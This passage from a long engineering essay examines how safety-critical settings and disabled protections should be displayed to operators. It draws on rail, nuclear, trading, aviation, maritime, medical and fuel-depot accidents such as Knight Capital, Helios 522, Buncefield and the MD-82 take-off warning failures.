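Stewart's letter also includes an account from High Speed 1, the line between London and the Channel Tunnel. There, the interlockings, the computers that prevent conflicting train movements, hold the restrictions. When the signallers' control system restarts, it reads the state of the line from the interlockings instead of using its own earlier record. When an interlocking restarts, it automatically applies all its remote protections. A restart may therefore slow trains unnecessarily, but it does not lift a restriction.

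Non-volatile memory preserves a restriction whether it is right or wrong, so it does not make a display accurate. Signallers still need to know whether a restriction they have just added or removed has taken effect.

### Alarm panels that stopped updating

A stale alarm panel is especially hard to notice because a working one is mostly dark. On 13 December 1992, the overhead annunciator at the Salem 2 nuclear reactor in New Jersey, a panel of windows that light up to signal alarms, stopped updating while the reactor was at full power, and the operators did not realise for 90 minutes. The NRC's *Improper Integration of Software into Operating Practices* (1993) traces the fault to a workstation where someone was trying to obtain data about the alarm system. A switch in the wrong position sent the typed commands to a high-priority link, and the mistyped commands happened to form a valid instruction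 that needed more input. The alarm computer suspended its other communications, including those with the panel, while it waited for that input.

The operators discovered the failure when a separate alarm printer recorded a change and the matching window did not respond. The printer helped because it did not depend on the link to the panel. An NRC inspection team (1993) found that the design gave other tasks priority over showing alarms and gave no sign that it had failed. The plant had not trained its operators to check the panel routinely. The failure did no harm, but it could have delayed the operators' response to a real fault.

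Two months earlier, all the main annunciators at the Callaway plant in Missouri had stopped working without the operators knowing. According to the NRC, engineers found out two days later, when they reviewed recorded data.

### The old code at Knight Capital

Software settings often exist in several copies, one on each computer that runs the program. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because one of its eight servers had the wrong code. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the sequence of events in its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

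Knight's order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Its software still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

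In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July technicians installed the new code on the servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth server. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

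The programme began on 1 August. Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them. The SEC thought the firm could have prevented the losses if it had included the messages in its monitoring.

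When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept sending more orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw large holdings building up on their risk monitor, but the monitor did not show the limits for each account, so staff had to know them already. The monitor also fell behind when trading was heavy.

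While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. New orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight were malfunctioning in the same way.

Displaying the flag would not have helped, because it was "yes" on the orders sent to every server, and its effect depended on the code that read it. The software version was therefore part of the safety-critical setting, and a display would have had to show it for each server. A spot check would probably have missed the error. If one of eight servers is wrong, checking one at random finds it one time in eight, and checking four finds it half the time.

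The SEC said that double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server. An automatic comparison would be more dependable than a second technician, who could overlook the same machine. There was also time to run one, because the technicians began installing the code five days before the programme started. Once trading began, losses averaged about $10 million a minute, too fast for a display alone to contain them. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking controls that would stop orders automatically. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

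Comparing copies also requires a trustworthy record of the correct version. At the Indian Point 3 nuclear plant in New York State, a supplier's technician reinstalled the software of a backup protection system in July 1992 from his own, uncontrolled copy. The plant had not kept a controlled copy. While adapting the software to the plant, the technician put a 40-second delay in the wrong place, so under some conditions the system would not have started the emergency feedwater pumps. According to the NRC, a routine test found the error on 31 December.

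### How to read a setting back

The designer should take the displayed value from the component that uses the setting. For a valve, this means using a sensor that responds to the valve itself. For software, it means reading the value that the running program is using, because someone may have edited the configuration file after the program started. The way to test whether an AI system's network is blocked is to try to connect through it. Even an automatic bypass lamp of the kind described in Regulatory Guide 1.47 can be wrong if its signal comes from the switch on the control panel.

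The reading should then reach the operator by a path that does not fail for the same reasons as the command's. A practical way to check this is to list everything a command passes through on its way to the component and everything a reading passes through on its way back. Anything on both lists could cause both to fail. On the Cambrian line, three threads were on both lists. Databases, power supplies and network switches belong on the lists too.

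Separate paths cost more and will sometimes disagree for harmless reasons, for example in the second or two after a change. The designer must therefore decide how long they may disagree before the display treats the setting as unknown. If separation is impractical, the next best choice is a monitor on the shared parts. It will detect a thread that has stopped, but it may miss one that keeps running and produces wrong results.

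The display should also show how old each value is. To make this possible, the component should send its settings at regular intervals, even if nothing has changed, and attach the time or a running count to each report. The time has to come from the component that uses the setting, because an intermediate server could put a new time on an old value. The Cambrian specification required the terminal to show the date and time continuously, but a running clock shows only that the terminal is working.

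When reports stop arriving, the display should replace the value with "unknown". The designer has to choose how long to wait. Suppose a component reports every half-second and the network loses one report in a hundred at random. If the display changes to "unknown" after three missing reports in a row, it will do so falsely about 60 times a year. If it waits for five, which takes two and a half seconds, it will do so less than once a century. Real networks tend to lose reports in bursts, so the designer should measure the gaps and may need to wait longer. For a setting that changes only a few times a year, waiting half a minute would usually do no harm.

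"Unknown" must look different from both the safe and the unsafe value, and operators need instructions for responding to it. Any interlock should treat "unknown" as unsafe. A frozen screen cannot change its values to "unknown", so a separate device should sound an alarm if the screen stops responding.

After a restart of any component along the path, the display should discard its old values and read every setting again, because a restart can change a protection without anyone intending it. At the Maine Yankee nuclear plant in March 1993, a technician restarted a control computer to clear some alarms and disabled a backup shutdown system. An engineer discovered this the next day, according to the NRC. The component should also report when it has no settings. An empty list from a radio block centre might mean that there are no restrictions, that the centre has lost them, or that the message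 was incomplete. A report of "0 restrictions since restart at 23:10" removes most of the ambiguity.

Finally, the display should compare every copy with the intended setting and name any that differ or do not respond. Comparing the copies only with one another is not enough, since all eight of Knight's servers matched after the firm removed the new code. Agreement is even weaker evidence when one copy is made from another. The Cambrian line's standby server copied the main server's database every five seconds, so it would have copied a corrupted entry too.

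### The procedure applied to the Cambrian line

On the Cambrian line, a designer could have kept the existing path through the server and added the age of each value, or built a separate path from the radio block centre to the terminal. The two designs would have exposed the failure at different times.

| Moment | Terminal in 2017 | Existing path, with the age of each value | Separate path |
|---|---|---|---|
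| The thread stops while the restrictions are still in force | Seven green flags | "Unknown" within seconds | Seven restrictions in force |
| The restart erases the restrictions | All the flags return together, in green | "Unknown" | None of the seven in force |
| The signallers compare the screen with the printed list | Complete match, button enabled | Nothing to match, button disabled | Seven missing, button disabled |

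Showing the age would have given the earlier warning. Records show that the server had sent the restrictions correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September, so the thread stopped some time in the next three weeks. If it stopped well before 19 October, the flags would have changed to "unknown" while trains were still receiving the restrictions, and technicians could have repaired the server before any were lost.

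The separate path would have given no warning at that stage, because the restrictions were in force. After the restart, it would have shown the signallers exactly what was missing, whereas from "unknown" they would have learned only that they should not trust the screen. Using both would have been best, but the cheaper change, showing the age of the flags, would have been enough to stop the signallers from relying on old flags when they unlocked the system.

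In either design, the button should become available only when a fresh and complete set of restrictions from the radio block centre matches the intended list. In 2017 the software was supposed to disable the button if it found a mismatch, but it could not find one because the thread had stopped. Requiring a match keeps the button disabled if the thread fails.

The signallers would still have needed a way to run trains in the meantime. They could not have re-entered the restrictions at the terminal, because the stopped thread would have rejected any change with an error message. The next day they gave drivers spoken and written instructions until the system returned to normal at 15:50. This was slow, but it kept trains running without relying on the screen.

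Drivers were another independent check, because they had to read about the restrictions in weekly notices and report any that did not appear in the cab. Three of the four drivers reported nothing, and the fourth reported the omission only after passing the crossing. RAIB suggested that railway staff rely so heavily on the system's speed information that it may override what they remember from the notices.

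## Presenting a setting so that operators notice it

Two lights at Three Mile Island correctly showed that the feedwater valves were closed, yet the operators took eight minutes to notice that they were. Aviation researchers have studied this kind of failure for decades, because an airliner's automation displays its settings in front of the pilots, who still miss changes in them. Some pilots never look at the indication, and others see it but don't realise what it means for the flight. A brighter lamp may help pilots notice the indication but does little to help them understand it.

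### Mode errors on the flight deck

An autopilot has many modes, and the same target altitude can lead to different flight paths depending on which mode is active. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) published a Boeing 757 captain's account of a mode error. The first officer had set a target of 6,100 feet and chosen a descent mode called "flight level change", which ignores altitude restrictions along the way. As the descent began, the captain was checking the flight computer's programming and the aircraft's position. The aircraft was supposed to cross a point on the approach at 10,000 feet or higher, but shortly before that point it was down to about 9,400 feet.

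The active modes appear as short text at the top of the main flight display. When a mode changes on a Boeing aircraft, a green box temporarily marks the new one. In Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots still missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied these errors in the 1990s, called the results "automation surprises". Pilots would find the aircraft doing something unexpected and have to work out which mode it was in. In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter (2001) explained that pilots are especially likely to miss changes they did not command. A sensor reading, a link to another system or a rule written by the designers can trigger such a change when the pilot has done nothing that would prompt them to check for it.

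### Norman's argument about feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed such problems on poor feedback, whereas many people blamed too much automation. In one of his cases, a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached the limit of its control. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In another case, a fuel leak was making one wing lighter than the other, and the autopilot corrected for the imbalance without alerting the crew. They discovered the leak only after the second officer mentioned a puzzling fuel gauge reading.

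The autopilot turned the wheel further and further to one side without alerting the crew. Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to make these corrections, and the captain would have started looking for the cause.

His third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod while its captain was incapacitated. The first officer called out that the approach was too low and got no answer, but he was not alarmed because this captain rarely answered. The master of the *Herald* was in much the same position when he heard nothing from the vehicle deck.

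Norman acknowledged a difficulty with his argument, which is that the pilots in the engine and fuel cases already had the information. The autopilot worked by turning the control wheel in front of them, but nobody attended to it in time. He called for continual feedback, admitted that nobody yet knew how to present it well, and warned against giving every instrument its own alarm. But his imaginary first officer speaks up only when the wheel correction becomes unusual. The example therefore supports a display that operators can consult at any time, together with a signal when something departs from what they expect.

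### Where airline pilots look

In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested how well pilots monitor a permanently visible mode display. *What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000) described the experiment. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, changed the runway and the route, and three times made the display show a mode that did not belong at that stage of the flight.

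Sarter (2024) summarised the results in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review that included her own study. The pilots looked at the main flight display 31 percent of the time and at the navigation display 25 percent. They looked at the mode text 2.5 percent of the time, or about a minute and a half in an hour's flight. On each of the three occasions when the mode text was wrong, 10 to 12 pilots looked at it, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed the error. The test was somewhat unfair, because the false text did not change how the aircraft flew, so the other instruments showed no sign of a problem.

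Another event in the same flight did have consequences. When the pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the autopilot switched to a mode that would keep the aircraft level when it should have started down. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that 4 of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was active before that point. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. Many pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

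A more conspicuous indication could have helped the seven pilots who apparently did not look. The nine who did look needed to know what the displayed text, "VNAV ALT", meant the aircraft would do. A message such as "will not descend at planned point" would have made this clear. Better training might also help, but pilots' knowledge of modes is patchy. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected actions by the automation. Between 19 and 86 percent of the answers were complete and correct, depending on the event.

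Other teams have found similar gaps in monitoring. In Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), an experimenter secretly selected the wrong descent mode during a simulated approach. Ten of 12 airline pilots failed to detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off its intended path. In a study by Björklund and colleagues (2006), which Sarter reviewed, 12 professional pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator through 418 mode changes and never looked at the display to verify about 40 percent of them. They did not check the mode changes they made themselves significantly more often than the automatic ones.

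The pilot flying checked 56 percent of the changes in that study, and the pilot monitoring checked 65 percent. If their lapses were independent, both would miss about 15 percent of the changes (0.44 × 0.35). The true figure is probably higher, because one radio call or checklist can occupy both pilots at once.

In a later study by Dill and Young (2015), ten crews flew simulated approaches, and at least one pilot was looking at the mode text about 12 percent of the time. That is well above the 2.5 percent in the 747 study, but it includes either pilot's glances and covers a busier part of the flight. None of these eye-tracking studies had more than about 20 pilots, so the percentages are rough. The studies also measured only where pilots looked. Mumaw and Billman recommended also checking whether the pilot takes the right action, and the same advice applies to acceptance tests of a new display.

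### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, on the evening of 10 June 1995 with more than 1,500 people aboard, none of whom were hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose less than an hour after it left Bermuda the previous day. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and does not correct for sideways drift.

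The receiver indicated the change with a brief chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and then showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" in small characters on its screen. No officer noticed the letters in more than 33 hours, although they regularly read positions from the same screen. The position was shown in large characters, was plausible, and looked no different from before.

The satellite receiver and the autopilot now used the same heading and speed to estimate the ship's position, so they agreed while the ship drifted off course. The autopilot could sound an alarm only if the two positions differed, so it did not sound one. The bridge also had a working Loran-C receiver, which calculates a position from radio stations on shore. Comparing the two receivers' positions would have revealed the error, but the officers treated the Loran-C as a backup and did not compare them.

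The brief chirp was easy to miss, and afterwards an officer had to read two small abbreviations to discover the fault. If the receiver had removed the position, or displayed "ESTIMATED, NO SATELLITES" across it, every officer who read the position would have seen the warning. Neither change would have needed extra panel space. Designers should show the state of a setting on the reading that depends on it, because operators already look there.

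### Signals at the edge of vision and on the skin

Many operators are looking at something else when a setting changes, so Sarter and her students tried signals suited to peripheral vision, which is poor at reading text but good at detecting movement and changes in brightness. *Peripheral visual feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) compared the usual mode text with a more conspicuous version of the text and with a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors of a desktop simulator. The participants were flight instructors. While flying the simulator and watching for other aircraft, they had to detect mode changes that they had not commanded.

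Both alternatives improved detection and shortened response times, and neither interfered with other visual tasks more than the ordinary text did. But Sarter reported that the pilots still missed many changes. A follow-up experiment found that detection fell when the signal appeared against a moving background of similar colour, which is common on modern flight displays. A coloured strip that stands out in the laboratory may therefore go unnoticed among other coloured, moving symbols.

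Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, tested vibration as a signal with three groups drawn from 21 flight instructors. One group received only visual signals, one felt a vibration on the wrist, and one received both. The visual group noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the two groups with vibration noticed nearly all of them. Vibration cut the response time for one kind of event from about five seconds to two, and saved about a second for most others. The benefit was greatest when the pilots were busiest. These figures come from Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000).

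The vibrations could also indicate which of two kinds of mode change had occurred. The researchers used the inner side of the wrist for one and the outer side for the other, and the pilots confused them in only 7 of 168 cases. They confused the colours of the peripheral lights in only 1 of 576 cases. However, pilots sometimes missed a vibration when the arm with the device was busy, for example moving a control, and vibration from the aircraft itself could mask the signal.

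These results are encouraging, but each group in the touch experiment had only seven people, who knew that mode changes were coming. An operator who feels one vibration in three months may not remember what it means. Other experiments with touch have had mixed results. Gilliland and Schlegel (1994), for instance, found that vibration applied to the head made people perform worse at other tasks. A wrist device might therefore not achieve near-perfect detection in a power station.

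### The pressurisation selector on Helios flight 522

A signal can mislead operators even when they all notice it. On 14 August 2005, a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios took off from Larnaca for Athens with its pressurisation selector in manual. Engineers had switched it to manual for a pressure test during the night and left it there. In automatic mode, the system adjusts a valve to hold cabin pressure as the aircraft climbs, but in manual the valve stays where someone sets it, and this one was partly open.

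According to the Greek Air Accident Investigation and Aviation Safety Board, the crew missed the selector's position during the preflight procedure, the checklist before engine start and the checklist after take-off. A green light on the overhead panel showed "MANUAL". Green was defensible because pilots sometimes choose manual mode on purpose, but pilots also associate green with a normal state. The light correctly showed the current setting but did not indicate that it differed from the intended one.

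As the aircraft climbed through about 12,000 feet, a horn warned of low cabin pressure. The same horn sounds on the ground when the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, and the investigators concluded that the crew mistook it for that warning, although in flight it could mean only low cabin pressure. The crew kept climbing. Caution lights also came on, and the captain discussed the cooling of electronic equipment with the airline's engineers by radio until lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots. The autopilot flew the aircraft on to the Athens area, where it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard.

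The crew noticed the horn but needed to know what it was warning them about, so a louder one would not have helped. Most pilots will have heard that horn more often for a take-off problem than for a loss of pressure, so the more familiar meaning came to mind first. The US Federal Aviation Administration later required separate lights on 737s to distinguish the two warnings.

The warning also came late. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, so when the horn sounded, the crew had only a few minutes left to reason well. The selector had been in the wrong position since before they boarded, so comparing its position with the intended one before take-off would have warned them while they were breathing normally and could correct it by turning a knob.

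### The CT overexposures and the value of a reference

An accurate display means little to an operator who doesn't know what number to expect. In February 2008, Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles changed its settings for CT scans of blood flow in the brain. In 2009, the FDA reported that 206 patients had received about 3 to 4 gray of radiation to the head over the 18 months after the change. The expected maximum was 0.5 gray. Some patients lost hair or developed reddened skin, and the hospital discovered the error after one of them reported hair loss.

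The scanner displayed the dose for each scan but no normal value beside it. The faulty settings produced a similar dose every time, so no reading stood out to staff. After a few weeks of seeing the wrong dose, they were more likely to take it for normal.

In 2010 the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, published a standard called Dose Check to give scanners something to compare with the dose. A hospital can enter a notification value for each type of scan, and the scanner warns the operator before the scan begins if the planned dose is higher. A separate, higher alert value applies to the total dose at one place on the body, and the operator must confirm before exceeding it.

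In 2011 the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended a notification value of 600 milligray for brain perfusion scans, the type involved at Cedars-Sinai. The FDA had suggested an alert value of 1,000. A normal scan of up to 500 milligray triggers neither warning. The Cedars-Sinai scans, at 3,000 to 4,000, would have been at least five times the notification value and three times the alert value. These thresholds can catch gross errors without interrupting normal work, but they would miss a smaller excess, such as a scan at 550.

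The warning still depends on someone entering the reference values. If a hospital leaves a field blank, the scanner has nothing to compare the dose with. If staff copy the value from the dose their own machine usually gives, they may make an existing error the standard. The reference should come from a source that the error could not have affected, such as a professional body's recommendation or a separately approved record of the intended settings.

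Showing the expected value beside the actual one also works for settings that are words or positions. If the display reads "Pressurisation: MANUAL, expected AUTO" instead of just "Pressurisation: MANUAL", operators don't have to remember what the setting should be. For a planned bypass, the expected value has to change with the work schedule. Otherwise the display will mark the bypass as an error during legitimate work and fail to mark it if it is forgotten afterwards.

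### Permanent displays and dark panels

A designer can show a setting all the time or only when it is wrong. Airbus uses the second approach on its overhead panels, where nearly all the lights are off in normal flight. One lit lamp among fifty dark ones is much easier to notice than one changed word among fifty permanent labels. A dark panel also requires very little attention while everything is normal.

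If a warning appears only when something is wrong, operators can't tell a healthy system from one with a dead lamp, a disconnected sensor or a take-off warning that has no electrical power. For the same reason, the operators at Salem 2 did not notice that their alarm panel had frozen. A lamp-test button helps identify failed bulbs, but it usually does not test the sensor, the wiring or the software that controls the lamp.

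The paired green and red lamps on British ferries avoid this problem, and they work well for a few doors. For 200 settings, the same scheme would put 200 green lamps on the panel and make a red one harder to find. One alternative is to leave the individual lamps dark and give operators a single light to check, which stays on only while fresh readings arrive from every component. The light has to depend on the readings, because one that only showed that the panel had power would have stayed on throughout the Salem failure.

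Dark panels suit a setting with one correct value, such as a closed door or an active alarm. They are a poor choice for a setting with several legitimate values, such as an autopilot mode or an AI agent's permission mode, if the operator needs to know the current value before acting. The display should then always be visible, close to the control or reading that depends on the mode. Operators may still stop reading it. Norman has warned that people who supervise reliable automation learn to be complacent over hundreds or thousands of uneventful hours. If the mode can change without a command, the designer should therefore add a signal that doesn't depend on the operator looking at the display.

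### Choosing between light, sound and touch

Sound reaches people wherever they are looking. Monk (1986) gave each keystroke a sound that depended on the active mode, which reduced mode errors by a third. Users heard which mode they were in at the moment when they could make a mistake. The method suits someone who is typing, but it would be intolerable in a control room where dozens of systems are running.

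A sound also ends, so a busy operator is left with no reminder, as with the chirp on the *Royal Majesty*. A lamp stays lit, but people also put off responding to it. Sarter cites an experiment by Latorella (1999) in which people began an interrupting task later when the request was visual, apparently because they could come back to the request. She also describes an experiment by McFarlane (1999) in which people responded quickly to immediate interruptions but made more mistakes in their ongoing work. When they could choose when to respond, they made fewer mistakes but risked leaving the interruption too long.

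| Signal | Reaches someone looking elsewhere | Remains after the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or small lamp | Rarely | Yes | People stop looking at it |
| Large light at the edge of vision | Often | Yes, if it stays lit | Moving or similarly coloured surroundings hide it |
| Sound | Usually | Only while it continues | The same sound can have several meanings |
| Vibration | Usually, if the person wears the device | Only while it continues | A busy arm or other vibration can mask it |

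A short sound followed by a lasting message suits most configuration errors. The message should give the setting's name, its current value and the expected value.

### The limit on alarms

The most serious objection to adding indicators is that operators already have too many. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds. They could not read them all or work out which mattered.

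Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, gives figures for judging alarm systems, stated as the load on one operator.

| Situation | Number of alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |
| Normal running | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
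| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive |

During normal running, a configuration display adds little to this load. One alarm every ten minutes is about 52,600 a year. The panel of 200 settings considered earlier would add 220 warnings a year, less than half a percent of that.

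Giving each setting its own alarm is dangerous when one event changes many settings at once. If a server fails and all 200 settings become "unknown", the operators would get 200 alarms within seconds, twice the number that counts as excessive for ten minutes. These would arrive just when the operators needed to deal with the failure itself. The display should give one alarm, such as "No data from server A: 200 settings unknown", and keep the full list on a screen the operators can open.

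Grouping alarms can hide a real error if the grouping lasts too long. Suppose the server restarts and 199 settings return to their intended values, but one comes back with a protection switched off. The display should clear the group alarm only when it has received every setting's value, and should give the incorrect setting its own alarm as soon as it appears. The priority of an alarm should depend on how soon someone has to act. A disabled protection that the plant may need within minutes should trigger a sound that interrupts the operator, while one that matters only during next week's start-up can wait in a list, as long as someone has to clear the list before starting up.

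## Tracking alarms and protections that are switched off

The hardest setting to display is one that disables a warning. A high-level alarm on a fuel tank is silent both when the tank has room for more fuel and when somebody has disabled the alarm. The same ambiguity affects any protection that rarely acts, including an AI safety classifier. Accident investigators have found disabled warnings at a British fuel depot and on several airliners, and in each case people had taken the silence for normal operation.

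### The level switch at Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, north of London, and its vapour exploded. The blast injured more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Britain's two regulators of major industrial hazards, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, wrote the official account, *Buncefield*, together as the Competent Authority.

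The tank had two protections against overfilling. A gauge sent the fuel level to the control room and triggered three alarms as the level rose. An independent switch above the highest of these was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. At 03:05 the gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in. All three alarms depended on the gauge's reading, so none sounded. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents, and the independent switch had not responded either.

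The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back into service. The lever could also go below horizontal, because the same model could detect low levels in other tanks. On Tank 912 the low position had no use and disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering, and they left it off.

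A technician could therefore raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a successful test and then disable the switch by letting the lever drop too far. The recorded result would be correct for the time of the test but not after the lever dropped. Lowering the lever set off no alarm, so the control room could not tell a disabled switch from a working one on a half-full tank.

Meanwhile, the switch had become more necessary because the gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle. They did not always record the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

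Comparing the tank's level with the flow of fuel could have exposed the stuck gauge, and later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the two did not match. Before a late increase, the pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour, enough to raise the level by about 9 percent of the tank's capacity every hour, so a reading that stayed flat for two and a half hours would have stood out. But the supervisors had no reading of the flow in that pipeline. They would also have needed to know the flow out of the tank, because a tank could supply road tankers while it was being filled.

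The control-room screen also showed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves. The button had never worked, and several supervisors did not know that. It was misleading because it implied a protection that the depot did not have.

After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal, so it can no longer be left in the wrong position. The regulators and the industry agreed on higher standards for large petrol stores. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* devoted its first 16 recommendations to keeping fuel inside the tanks. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

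### The silent take-off warning at Detroit

On 16 August 1987, the pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the movable panels on the wings that give extra lift at low speed. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-82, hit a light pole and crashed, killing 156 people, two of them on the ground. The pilots had not carried out the taxi checklist, which began with the flaps. A take-off warning, with a horn and a voice naming the incorrect setting, should still have sounded when they advanced the throttles, but the cockpit recording contains neither.

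The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked out why the take-off warning had not sounded partly from the stall warning on the same recording. The stall warning speaks the word "stall" through two channels slightly out of step, which produces an echo, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988). The recording had no echo, so one channel was dead, and that channel shared a power supply with the take-off warning. The investigators concluded that the power had stopped at a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. They could not tell whether someone had opened the breaker on purpose, an overload had tripped it, or a film on its contacts had blocked the current while it looked closed.

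The warning unit monitored about 80 percent of its own components and had a fault light in the cockpit. The light did not come on in this case because the unit did not count a loss of incoming power as a fault. The manufacturer had installed the light to tell technicians when to replace the unit, and the logic was sensible for that purpose because a unit without power might not be broken. But for a pilot, a dark light could mean either that the warnings worked or that some of them had no power.

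When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the system, it approved a failure analysis that wrongly stated that the light would come on if the power failed. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved the analysis even without this mistake. The agency considered the warning non-essential because pilots had other ways to check the flaps.

The warning had worked about two hours earlier, when a first officer travelling in the cockpit heard its "flaps, flaps" alert after the aircraft landed at Saginaw. A test before the day's first flight would therefore have found nothing wrong. The crew's check of the circuit breakers at Detroit took no more than two seconds, and the breaker could also have opened after that.

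The manufacturer later asked the NTSB to reopen the case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), the manufacturer said the pilots might have pulled a circuit breaker to disconnect a similar alarm on another MD-80 two days before the crash. The manufacturer had an interest in this explanation, and even if true, it would not prove what happened at Detroit. But it is plausible that crews sometimes silence nuisance alarms this way, and an open breaker is easy to overlook in a dim cockpit.

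Two weeks after the crash, the manufacturer recommended testing the warning before every flight. The NTSB supported this but noted that the test cannot reveal a failure that happens later. It also wanted the fault light to come on when the power failed. In November 1988 the FAA sought a cockpit light for take-off alarms, which would cost about $1,050 per aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FAA Seeks Takeoff Alarm Lights for Commercial Jets*.

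### The same silence at Madrid

On 20 August 2008, the crew of Spanair flight 5022 took off from Madrid in another MD-82 without extending the flaps and slats. The crash killed 154 of the 172 people aboard. Spain's accident investigation commission, the CIAIAC, found that the pilots had missed several chances to set or check the flaps and that the take-off warning had again failed to sound. The CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011) could not establish why the warning had failed, but it examined one relay closely.

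That relay signals to several systems whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. In flight it turns off the take-off warning and lets a heater warm the probe that measures outside air temperature. If the relay sticks in the "air" position on the ground, the warning stays off and the heater comes on.

On their first attempt to leave Madrid, the pilots noticed that the probe was overheating, with a reading that reached 104°C, and returned to the parking area. Technicians opened the heater's circuit breaker, and the aircraft set off again. Nobody connected the hot probe with the take-off warning. If the relay was at fault, the high temperature was the only sign that the warning was off, and the technicians removed that sign by disconnecting the heater.

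Their maintenance manual had no section on a probe that heated up on the ground, although Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, had received 103 reports of improper probe heating. Replacing this relay was the most common remedy. When investigators later disconnected the relay's power on a similar aircraft, the take-off warning stopped working, and the only abnormal reading in the cockpit was the probe's temperature.

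Spanair's manual required crews to test the warning only before the first flight of the day, and this aircraft had already flown from Barcelona that morning. A 1988 FAA study had concluded that warning systems of this generation were reliable enough if crews made the checks that manufacturers recommended. An airline that tested the warning only once a day therefore had a less reliable system than the FAA had assessed, even with identical equipment.

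The CIAIAC also noticed that an aircraft of this type was not allowed to depart with the take-off warning out of order, yet the system gave the crew no indication when it failed. The pilots could obey the rule only if they happened to test the warning after the fault began.

In October 2008 the European Aviation Safety Agency required a test of the warning before every flight for these aircraft in the European Union. The FAA only recommended the test, and the CIAIAC asked the FAA to make it compulsory. The commission also wanted both agencies to require either that no single failure could disable the warning or that the crew would receive a clear indication when it failed. It also recommended adding a test of the warning to the instructions for dispatching an aircraft with a probe-heating fault, so that technicians would no longer have to know about the relay.

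In a related accident at Dallas in 1988, the take-off warning on a Delta Boeing 727 failed for a third reason. A throttle switch did not close when the pilots advanced the throttle, so the warning never sounded. No single check would have reliably caught all three faults.
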